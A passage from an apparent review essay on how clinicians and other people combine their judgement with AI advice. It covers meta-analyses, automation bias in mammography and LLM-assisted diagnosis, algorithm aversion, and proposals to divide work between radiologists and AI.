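Even if feedback works, clinics often can't give it as promptly as laboratories can. In this respect, the experiments without feedback, which Berger and colleagues regard as handicapped, may be more realistic. None of the experiments is very realistic in other respects, since all 370 effect sizes come from laboratory or online settings.

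### Could they have known the right answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers should check whether a perfectly rational person could have used a machine well with the information the experiment provided before concluding that people used it badly.

A simplified version of their example shows how this can fail. Participants decide whether to book flights, and a program predicts which will be late. They know that the program correctly classifies 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones, and that they lose the same amount for every wrong decision, but not how common delays are. If half of all flights are late, a flight the program flags has an 80 percent chance of being late, and they shouldn't book it. If only one in ten is late, the chance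 is 31 percent, and they should book it despite the warning. A participant who follows the program in the second case looks over-reliant, but she had no way of knowing which case she was in.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The test applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Another problem was that at least 14 studies paid participants a flat fee, whether or not they were right.

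I think this probably damages the pooled averages less than it might seem, because a randomised experiment can still show that people did better with the machine than without it, as Hullman and colleagues accept.

 

The objection applies more to researchers' explanations of those results. A person working with a machine may do worse than the machine alone because she is biased, or because the experimenters never told her how often the machine is wrong on similar cases. A hospital can address the second cause. But doctors often don't get this information either, so a poorly informed participant may behave much like a doctor using a new program.

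### Clinical studies

The averages so far mix doctors with students and paid online workers. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The general syntheses show the same pattern, so medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Results also depended on whether clinicians saw the AI's output during or after their own assessment.

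Other reviews of medical studies sound more favourable, partly because they apply an easier test. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a "benefit" may only mean that clinicians did better than they would have alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies, with mixed results. Experienced clinicians may gain less than inexperienced ones, although the findings on this also conflict.

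### Choosing one system for one task

A hospital considering a program that reads chest scans can learn very little from the average of −0.23, because the experiments differ so much. In the 2024 synthesis, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, a range that runs from large losses to large gains. Among the 315 effect sizes for decisions scored by accuracy, 140 (44 percent) were positive, meaning the pair beat its better member, even though the average was negative.

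Small meta-analyses have the same problem in a more extreme form. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled two studies that scored clinicians on diagnosis and treatment decisions. Access to a language model raised scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. But the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two studies are far too few to show how much results vary between hospitals.

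The hospital would learn more by testing the program on its own scans with its own radiologists, and recording scores for the radiologists alone, the program alone, and the radiologists using the program. It also has to decide which comparison matters. If the law or its own rules prevent the program from deciding alone, the hospital needs to know whether radiologists do better with the program than without it, and the averages for that comparison are encouraging. If the program could decide alone, the hospital needs to know whether radiologists using the program do better than the program alone.

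Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in settings such as radiology and bail, a rare error can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person involved even if the machine is more accurate on average. If a radiologist wrongly overrides the program on three harmless shadows and catches one tumour it missed, the pair is less accurate than the program alone, but most patients would still want her to look.

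## Overreliance: following the machine when it is wrong

A physician in Lahore over-relied on a diagnostic program when she gave up a correct diagnosis of myasthenia gravis because the program answered ALS. If she stopped thinking about the antibodies in the patient's blood once she saw that answer, the cause was automation bias. But she may have weighed the antibodies against the electromyogram the program cited, remembered that such programs are usually right, and concluded that the electromyogram settled the diagnosis. In that case her trust was reasonable, and the program happened to be wrong.

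The patient gets the same wrong diagnosis whether or not the physician looked at the evidence, but a warning to look again would help only a physician who hadn't looked. To show automation bias, an experiment must establish both what people would have answered without the machine and that they had evidence that should have changed their minds. Several of the best-known experiments establish only one of these, or neither.

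### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Research on automation bias began with aircraft. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events when it failed to prompt them, which the researchers called errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following recommendations that contradicted both their training and the instruments, which were always right. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task. Everyone had the correct information in front of them, so reasonable trust in the computer is a weak explanation for these errors.

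Errors of commission and omission both occur in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians made an error of commission by accepting the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary drugs. A radiologist who misses a tumour because the program left it unmarked makes an error of omission.

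### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known medical demonstration of overreliance is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and rated each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

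| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 scans with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists got two or three right on average. Very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got five or six right, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more suspicious than it was, a mistake that could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

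These figures are easy to over-read. The system was a simulation, which let the researchers plant errors where they wanted them, and they made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong. Suppose radiologists give up a correct answer on half of the scans where a program is wrong. A program that is wrong 30 percent of the time would then cause new errors on 15 percent of scans, and one that is wrong 4 percent of the time would cause them on 2 percent. (With the better program, radiologists might follow a wrong suggestion more readily, because they would have less reason to suspect it.)

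Dratsch and colleagues also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but they did not report how accurately the radiologists read scans without any suggestion, so the результат cannot show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent of the 12 scans correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the scans were hard and they would have rated only 30 percent correctly, the drop was 10 points. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than a demonstration of harm.

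A newer experiment supplies the missing baseline and tests readers with a commercial AI product. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judge 60 mammograms unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer on 14 of the scans. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided (about ten of the 14 cancers) to 39 percent with the AI (five or six).

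False alarms had the opposite effect, with readers' specificity rising from 21 percent to 39 percent on 14 scans where the AI had marked something harmless. One reason may be that a reader can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but has nothing to check when a mark is missing. Each mark also carried a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan on which the AI placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

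Greater reluctance to recall women in the second round would also explain why the readers found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read unaided first, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. But the order alone can't easily explain a loss of 32 points on exactly the cancers that the AI missed.

Smaller errors may mislead less often, though a one-category error in a mammogram rating can still decide whether a woman has a biopsy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study from Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first unaided and later with an AI. The researchers had shifted the AI's rating by one category in 30 percent of cases. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging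 Insider*.

### When people answer first

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

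Participants' accuracy fell from 62.3 to 57.5 percent when the AI was wrong and rose from 49.2 to 62.6 percent when it was right. A program barely better than a coin toss therefore raised overall accuracy from 52 percent to about 61. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy more than that of qualified radiographers (9.6 points against 4.3), and students more often said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (33 percent of the time against 19).

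The loss is far smaller than the gap that Dratsch and colleagues found, partly because it compares wrong advice with no advice, while their gap compares wrong advice with right advice. People who have already committed to an answer may also be less likely to change it. The 4.8 points are a net figure, so some participants may have switched away from right answers while others corrected wrong ones on a second look. The reported changes were statistically significant for the cases that the AI got right and for those with an abnormality, but not for the cases that it got wrong. Each participant judged only three examinations, and 40 of the 94 did so on a mobile phone, so none of these numbers would transfer to a hospital.

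### Training in AI and training in medicine

The Lahore case comes from a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

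Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That figure averages all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups scored equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them.

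The trial shows that physicians could still follow wrong advice after taking the course. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also doesn't show whether physicians did worse with an adviser that was wrong half the time than they would have with no adviser, because nobody worked without one.

Clinical training seems to protect better against overreliance. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases as text, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw one of the two. Because the same cases appeared with right and wrong estimates, differences in difficulty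 can't explain the results.

Residents in their first three years chose the right next step (such as a biopsy or routine screening) in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's risk estimates were sound and 45.3 percent when they were wrong. When the patient had cancer and the AI understated the risk, their accuracy fell from 92 to 48 percent. The accuracy of residents in their fourth or fifth year hardly changed, at 90.7 percent with sound estimates and 89.3 percent with wrong ones. Their median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when these were sound and 1 when they were wrong, so they could tell the two apart. Among residents in their first three years, confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

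When the AI's estimate was wrong but the resident had put the findings in the correct category, the resident's management decision still followed the AI in 19.4 percent of cases. This is closer than most results to automation bias in the strict sense, because the correct category shows that the resident had understood the evidence.

Experience protected these residents almost completely, but very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment got fewer than half of the misleading scans right. The format of the cases may explain this. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, so a resident who knew the rules could work out the answer. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has to decide what she is seeing before she can apply any rule, and a suggestion can affect that step too. The size of the difference is also very uncertain, because there were only ten residents in each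 group.

Other studies also found that people with more expertise are less likely to follow a machine's wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion from a language model. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that when a program gave the wrong answer, trainees got none of the cases right, while fully trained clinicians got two thirds right. But only 21 clinicians took part, and each saw two cases with the program's help.

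### When the outcomes contradict the machine

In most of these experiments, participants never learned which answers were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave immediate feedback to 223 people who said they were physicians, across two experiments. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

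| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Gave the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels when treating patients, and at the end they still believed the drug worked better for patients labeled "high sensitivity". They also believed that a useless drug worked.

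Someone who began the first experiment trusting the AI's labels had no strong reason to stop. Physicians treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with 14 of 30 under the other label. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would have thought the AI was right, although her own choices had produced the difference. She should have compared only the patients she treated, but she had treated about 27 under one label and 17 under the other, so few that a gap of 15 percentage points in either direction could easily arise by chance.

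This defence is weaker for the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered under either label, whether or not the physician treated them. She left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which should have made her doubt the drug.

The AI may have contributed little to that second mistake, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. The new experiments had no group whose labels came from another source, such as a laboratory test, so they can't show that physicians deferred to AI in particular. The researchers accept that deference may have been sensible with an unfamiliar disease and no background information, but argue that the physicians' final estimates of the drug's effectiveness should have followed the recoveries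 they had seen.

### A label on two faces

Face matching shows more clearly how a machine's answer affects a person's judgement. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate, on a scale, how sure they were that two photographs showed the same person. Some pairs carried a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them the same or different. The label moved the ratings by a full step.

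The researchers then found that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling a pair a match. After seeing "same person", volunteers accepted weaker evidence. They could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, an ability that would have suffered if they had stopped looking carefully.

In police work, a human check on a machine's answer can have very little value. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had linked a blurred still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The police had then put his photograph in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft. Her choice was of little use as a second opinion because a search program selects people who resemble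 the image, so an innocent man it returns is likely to be the best match in the line-up too. If the thief's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however similar he looks. A case like this can't show how often such errors happen, since nobody counts the searches in which an officer correctly rejected the program's candidate.

### Why people follow

The oldest explanation for overreliance is that people follow the machine to save effort. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, suggested that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. Eye tracking gives some support. On cancers that the AI had missed, Taib and colleagues recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6 percent seems small beside the fall in sensitivity, although a reader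 might miss a tumour by skipping only one spot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. They could be saving effort, but their trust could also be reasonable, because someone who can't check an answer has less evidence to weigh against it. In the face-matching experiment, people followed the labels even though they examined the faces just as well, so saving effort can't fully explain overreliance.

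Time pressure probably makes overreliance worse, but people also over-rely without it. The residents answered an online form unsupervised, with no time limit. None of these experiments compared hurried people with unhurried ones, so they can't show how much time pressure adds.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. The volunteers who compared faces shifted their judgments just as far when the label came from a person. In the double-reading study described earlier, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a wrong first opinion from the AI as after a wrong one from a colleague. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, but these readers clearly didn't treat it as an unquestionable authority.

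A good record should make people more willing to follow an AI's suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but had no comparison group that started with a poor record. In other studies, the link between trust and behaviour looks weak. In the first of the drug experiments, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Trust among Rainey and colleagues' participants fell from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3, but the study was too short to show whether they then followed the AI less.

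In these studies, the best predictor of overreliance is how much a person knows about the case. This is consistent with both automation bias and reasonable trust, since a resident who is unsure of her own judgement has good reason to rely on someone else's.

### When following is the right policy

Guo and colleagues' objection to counting by outcome matters most when the machine is more accurate than the person. If a doctor is right on 80 percent of scans and a program is right on 90 percent, with independent errors, she would cut her mistakes from 20 in 100 scans to 10 by always adopting the program's answer. On the 10 scans the program gets wrong, however, she would go from 8 right answers to none. An experimenter who tested her only on those scans might conclude that the program was dangerous, even though it had halved her mistakes overall.

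The experiments come close to doing this, because they contain far more machine errors than a good program would make. A radiologist who followed every suggestion on Dratsch's last 40 mammograms would have scored 70 percent, so following them all was a bad policy for anyone who could reach 80. But the radiologists had no way to know that. If someone knows only that an adviser has been right ten times out of ten, the chance that it is right next time is 11 in 12, or about 92 percent, by a standard rule of thumb.

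This defence applies to a doctor with no other evidence, but not to the people in the flight simulator, whose instruments contradicted the computer, or to a resident who recognises a suspicious finding and then sends the patient home because of the program's score. It also assumes that the program is better on this kind of case, but a program that is accurate on average can still regularly miss one type of tumour. Errors of omission are harder to defend, because a radiologist who searches less carefully when the program marks nothing loses evidence that could have given her reason to disagree.

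Some overreliance will remain even if doctors use a program as well as anyone could. A doctor could be certain of never following a wrong recommendation only by ignoring the program altogether, and in the example she would then go back to making 20 mistakes in every 100 scans.

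## Underreliance: dismissing the machine when it is right

Few doctors ignore a program altogether, but many give its answer less weight than it deserves. People do the same with advice from other people, and psychologists had measured this well before hospitals began buying diagnostic programs.

### Advice from other people

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the habit egocentric discounting. Researchers usually measure it with the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 37 percent of the way when the adviser was described in neutral terms, 32 percent when the description suggested poor advice and 48 percent when it suggested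 good advice.

If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each does best to average their two estimates, which cuts the typical error by 29 percent. Moving only 37 percent of the way toward the other person's estimate still cuts it by 27 percent, so someone who discounts an equally accurate adviser loses little accuracy. Someone who discounts a better adviser loses more. If the adviser's typical error is half her own, she should move 80 percent of the way, which would cut her error by 55 percent. Moving 48 percent of the way cuts it by only 43 percent, less than the 50 percent she would get by copying the advice. She does better than she would alone but worse than the adviser alone, a pattern called augmentation without complementarity, which also appears in the pooled experiments with machines.

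The real losses are probably larger, because very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. Someone who copies the advice 37 times in 100 and otherwise ignores it also has an average weight of 0.37, but she gains nothing from an adviser who is only as accurate as she is.

The leading explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. A doctor who suspects a fracture can point to the line on the scan and the way the patient fell, but the program gives her only "no fracture, 85 percent". This explanation fits studies cited by Bailey and colleagues, in which people took more advice when they knew little about the question or found it difficult. Anchoring on the first estimate may also contribute, and *Algorithm-based advice taking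 and clinical judgement* notes that both causes can operate at once.

Ignorance of an adviser's accuracy can't fully explain why people underuse good advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. They saw each adviser's answer and confidence, and learned the right answer after every trial. In the second of two experiments, the researchers also described to participants their own abilities and each adviser's. People adjusted to the different advisers but still gave their own judgement too much weight, and they missed the most benefit when the adviser was good. Participants still didn't know why an adviser gave a particular answer, but they could have done better without that information.

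*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but defends them by arguing that they bring habits from a world in which trusting too readily can be very harmful. That would explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't make it any more accurate when the adviser is a well-tested program.

### Aversion and appreciation

People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

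Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In experiments summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), members of the public moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This held even for predictions of romantic attraction, where other researchers had expected aversion.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Appreciation also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. Expertise seems to matter too, since seventy national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than the public did. These professionals heavily discounted any advice, so they may simply have trusted themselves,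 though the result is sometimes cited as aversion among experts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) adds that aversion is stronger in high-risk decisions and subjective ones (the romantic predictions are an exception).

A doctor is likely to underrely on a program for nearly all of these reasons. She is an expert with her own opinion, the stakes are high, and if she uses the program long enough she will see it fail.

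A doctor may also override the machine to protect her reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast an outcome using private information and an algorithm's signal. Skilled workers sometimes have good reason to override the algorithm, so overriding it makes a worker look skilled. Less skilled workers then override it too, although their forecasts would be more accurate if they followed it. The model shows that aversion can be rational for the worker, but not how often doctors behave this way.

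### Chest X-rays with and without predictions

The most detailed evidence about underreliance among professionals comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
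|---|---|---|
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and prediction |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and prediction |

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use the history. For each condition, such as an airspace opacity (a cloudy patch in the lung), it gave a probability. The radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

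Most radiologists never saw the same patient twice, but 33 judged every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and another 35 judged each patient without the AI's prediction and then with it. For these two smaller groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the prediction.

No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so "accuracy" means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants. Its AUC, the chance of rating a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

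Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4 percent closer to the experts' verdicts, which suggests that they had useful information the AI lacked. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, even though the radiologists moved their probabilities 18 percent closer to the AI's. Only 16 percent of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

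The average hid both gains and losses. Predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure but harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

### Two readings of the same shadow

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines all the information correctly. This meets the earlier objection to counting errors by outcome. Their model is

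log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A rational radiologist who measured the AI's evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A prediction that should multiply the odds of disease by ten, if it were independent evidence, multiplied them by only about 1.8. The researchers call this automation neglect. They found it in all three versions of the model they tested.

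The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because radiologists, besides underweighting them, treated them as independent of their own readings. Underweighting can't explain the harm, since a radiologist who moves in the right direction but stops too soon is still closer to the right probability than she was before.

Suppose a condition is as likely to be present as absent, and a radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it. She should put the probability at 80 percent. If a blood test then points to the condition just as strongly, and its errors are unrelated to the shadow, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94 percent. If the second opinion instead comes from an AI that detects the same shadow on the same X-ray and also gives 80 percent, she has learned nothing new about the patient, and the probability is still 80 percent. In practice the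 AI may detect something she missed, so the right answer usually lies between 80 and 94 percent.

The same mistake can even move her in the wrong direction. If 10 percent of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance of having it, the prediction taken alone is a warning. But she has already seen the shadow, and if the AI usually gives 70 percent to patients who have both such a shadow and the condition, a prediction of 30 percent should reassure her.

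Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this second error would affect someone who made it, then measured how the radiologists did.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the experts |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
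| Moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is how a fairly accurate AI can leave average performance where it was.

Both errors are inferences from a statistical model, because nobody asked the radiologists how they had combined the evidence. The researchers had not registered that part of the analysis in advance. Still, the model needs the second error to reproduce the pattern of gains and losses. The errors partly offset each other, because counting the same evidence twice does less harm when the second count gets little weight. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore make some of their readings worse.

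### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is often cited as proof that doctors dismiss good advice. In late 2023, the trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

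Sánchez points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial never tested why physicians with GPT-4 fell so far short of the model. They may have rejected its correct suggestions. They may also never have received them, because the physicians wrote their own questions, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. More than a quarter of the participants had used such a model once or never. Without the physicians' first answers, nobody can count the cases of underreliance. (Everett and colleagues later redesigned the workflow in response.)

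Many physicians did change their minds when researchers showed them an answer. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about the patient's care. At first, only 12 percent correctly chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The physicians then read a prepared response from GPT-4 for two of the questions and could question the model directly for the other two. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 percent in the group that saw a white male patient and from 63 to 80 percent in the group that saw a Black female patient. Because the experiment used a single case, it shows that physicians can be persuaded but doesn't measure how often this happens.

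### Holding on to the first answer

In *Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six studies with more than 300 clinicians. The clinicians read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy recordings, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they kept their own 72 percent of the time. Accuracy still rose, by 2 points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the results.

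Cabitza and colleagues attribute underreliance to self-anchoring, the pull of one's own first answer. They measure it by comparing how often clinicians kept a wrong answer after correct advice with how often they corrected it. The pooled odds of keeping it were roughly twice the odds of correcting it. Overreliance was much rarer than justified refusal, and the researchers conclude that underreliance is more common and more serious than overreliance.

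The habit is clearest in the knee scans. Twelve radiologists read 120 scans each, and Campagner and colleagues, whose studies overlap with these, report a self-anchoring ratio of 6.94 for this task. That ratio and the counts given earlier let us estimate how often the radiologists switched.

| When the radiologist and the AI disagreed | Kept first answer | Switched | Share switched |
|---|---|---|---|
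| AI right | 238 | about 40 | 14% |
| AI wrong | 202 | about 27 | 12% |

The radiologists were hardly more likely to accept good advice than bad. They resisted the AI's mistakes only because they seldom changed their minds at all. So a low rate of overreliance is not evidence that clinicians can recognise a machine's errors.

By contrast, seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44 percent of conflicts and gained about 9 points, the largest improvement in the six studies, although the AI was less accurate than they were. With seven readers and 12 images, the result could be partly luck. Both papers come from the same research group, so they amount to one body of evidence. Answering first may also have made the clinicians more reluctant to switch.

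### One reader for each case

If radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own so badly, perhaps hospitals shouldn't ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 a case and the AI nothing. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, but they should see the AI's prediction in only a few of them.

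Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's co-authors, reached a similar view with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose. One is the kind of triage that Rajpurkar outlined at the transplant symposium, with some cases going to the AI alone. The other two divide the work within a case, so that the AI might summarise a patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. It doesn't offer a second opinion on the diagnosis in either role. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test all three.

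The argument depends on the radiologists' errors persisting, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants had seen fifty examples of the AI's output but did not have months of experience working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism. They initially rejected 30 percent of its flags. By the second year they rejected only 12 percent, though some radiologists still rejected half. Behaviour can clearly change with use, but the lower rejection rate might mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or that they had stopped checking it. We can't use patient mortality, which didn't change, to distinguish between these explanations.

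Averages may also be the wrong basis for the decision, since 48 percent of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment did better with predictions. A hospital could give the AI to those radiologists if it knew who they were. Experience and unaided accuracy don't identify them reliably, but Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

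The calculation also treats one condition at a time. An AI may rule out an airspace opacity by itself, but if a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, this saves little of her time. She might also read differently once she knew the AI was handling the easy cases. And nobody would catch the AI's confident mistakes on the cases it decides alone.

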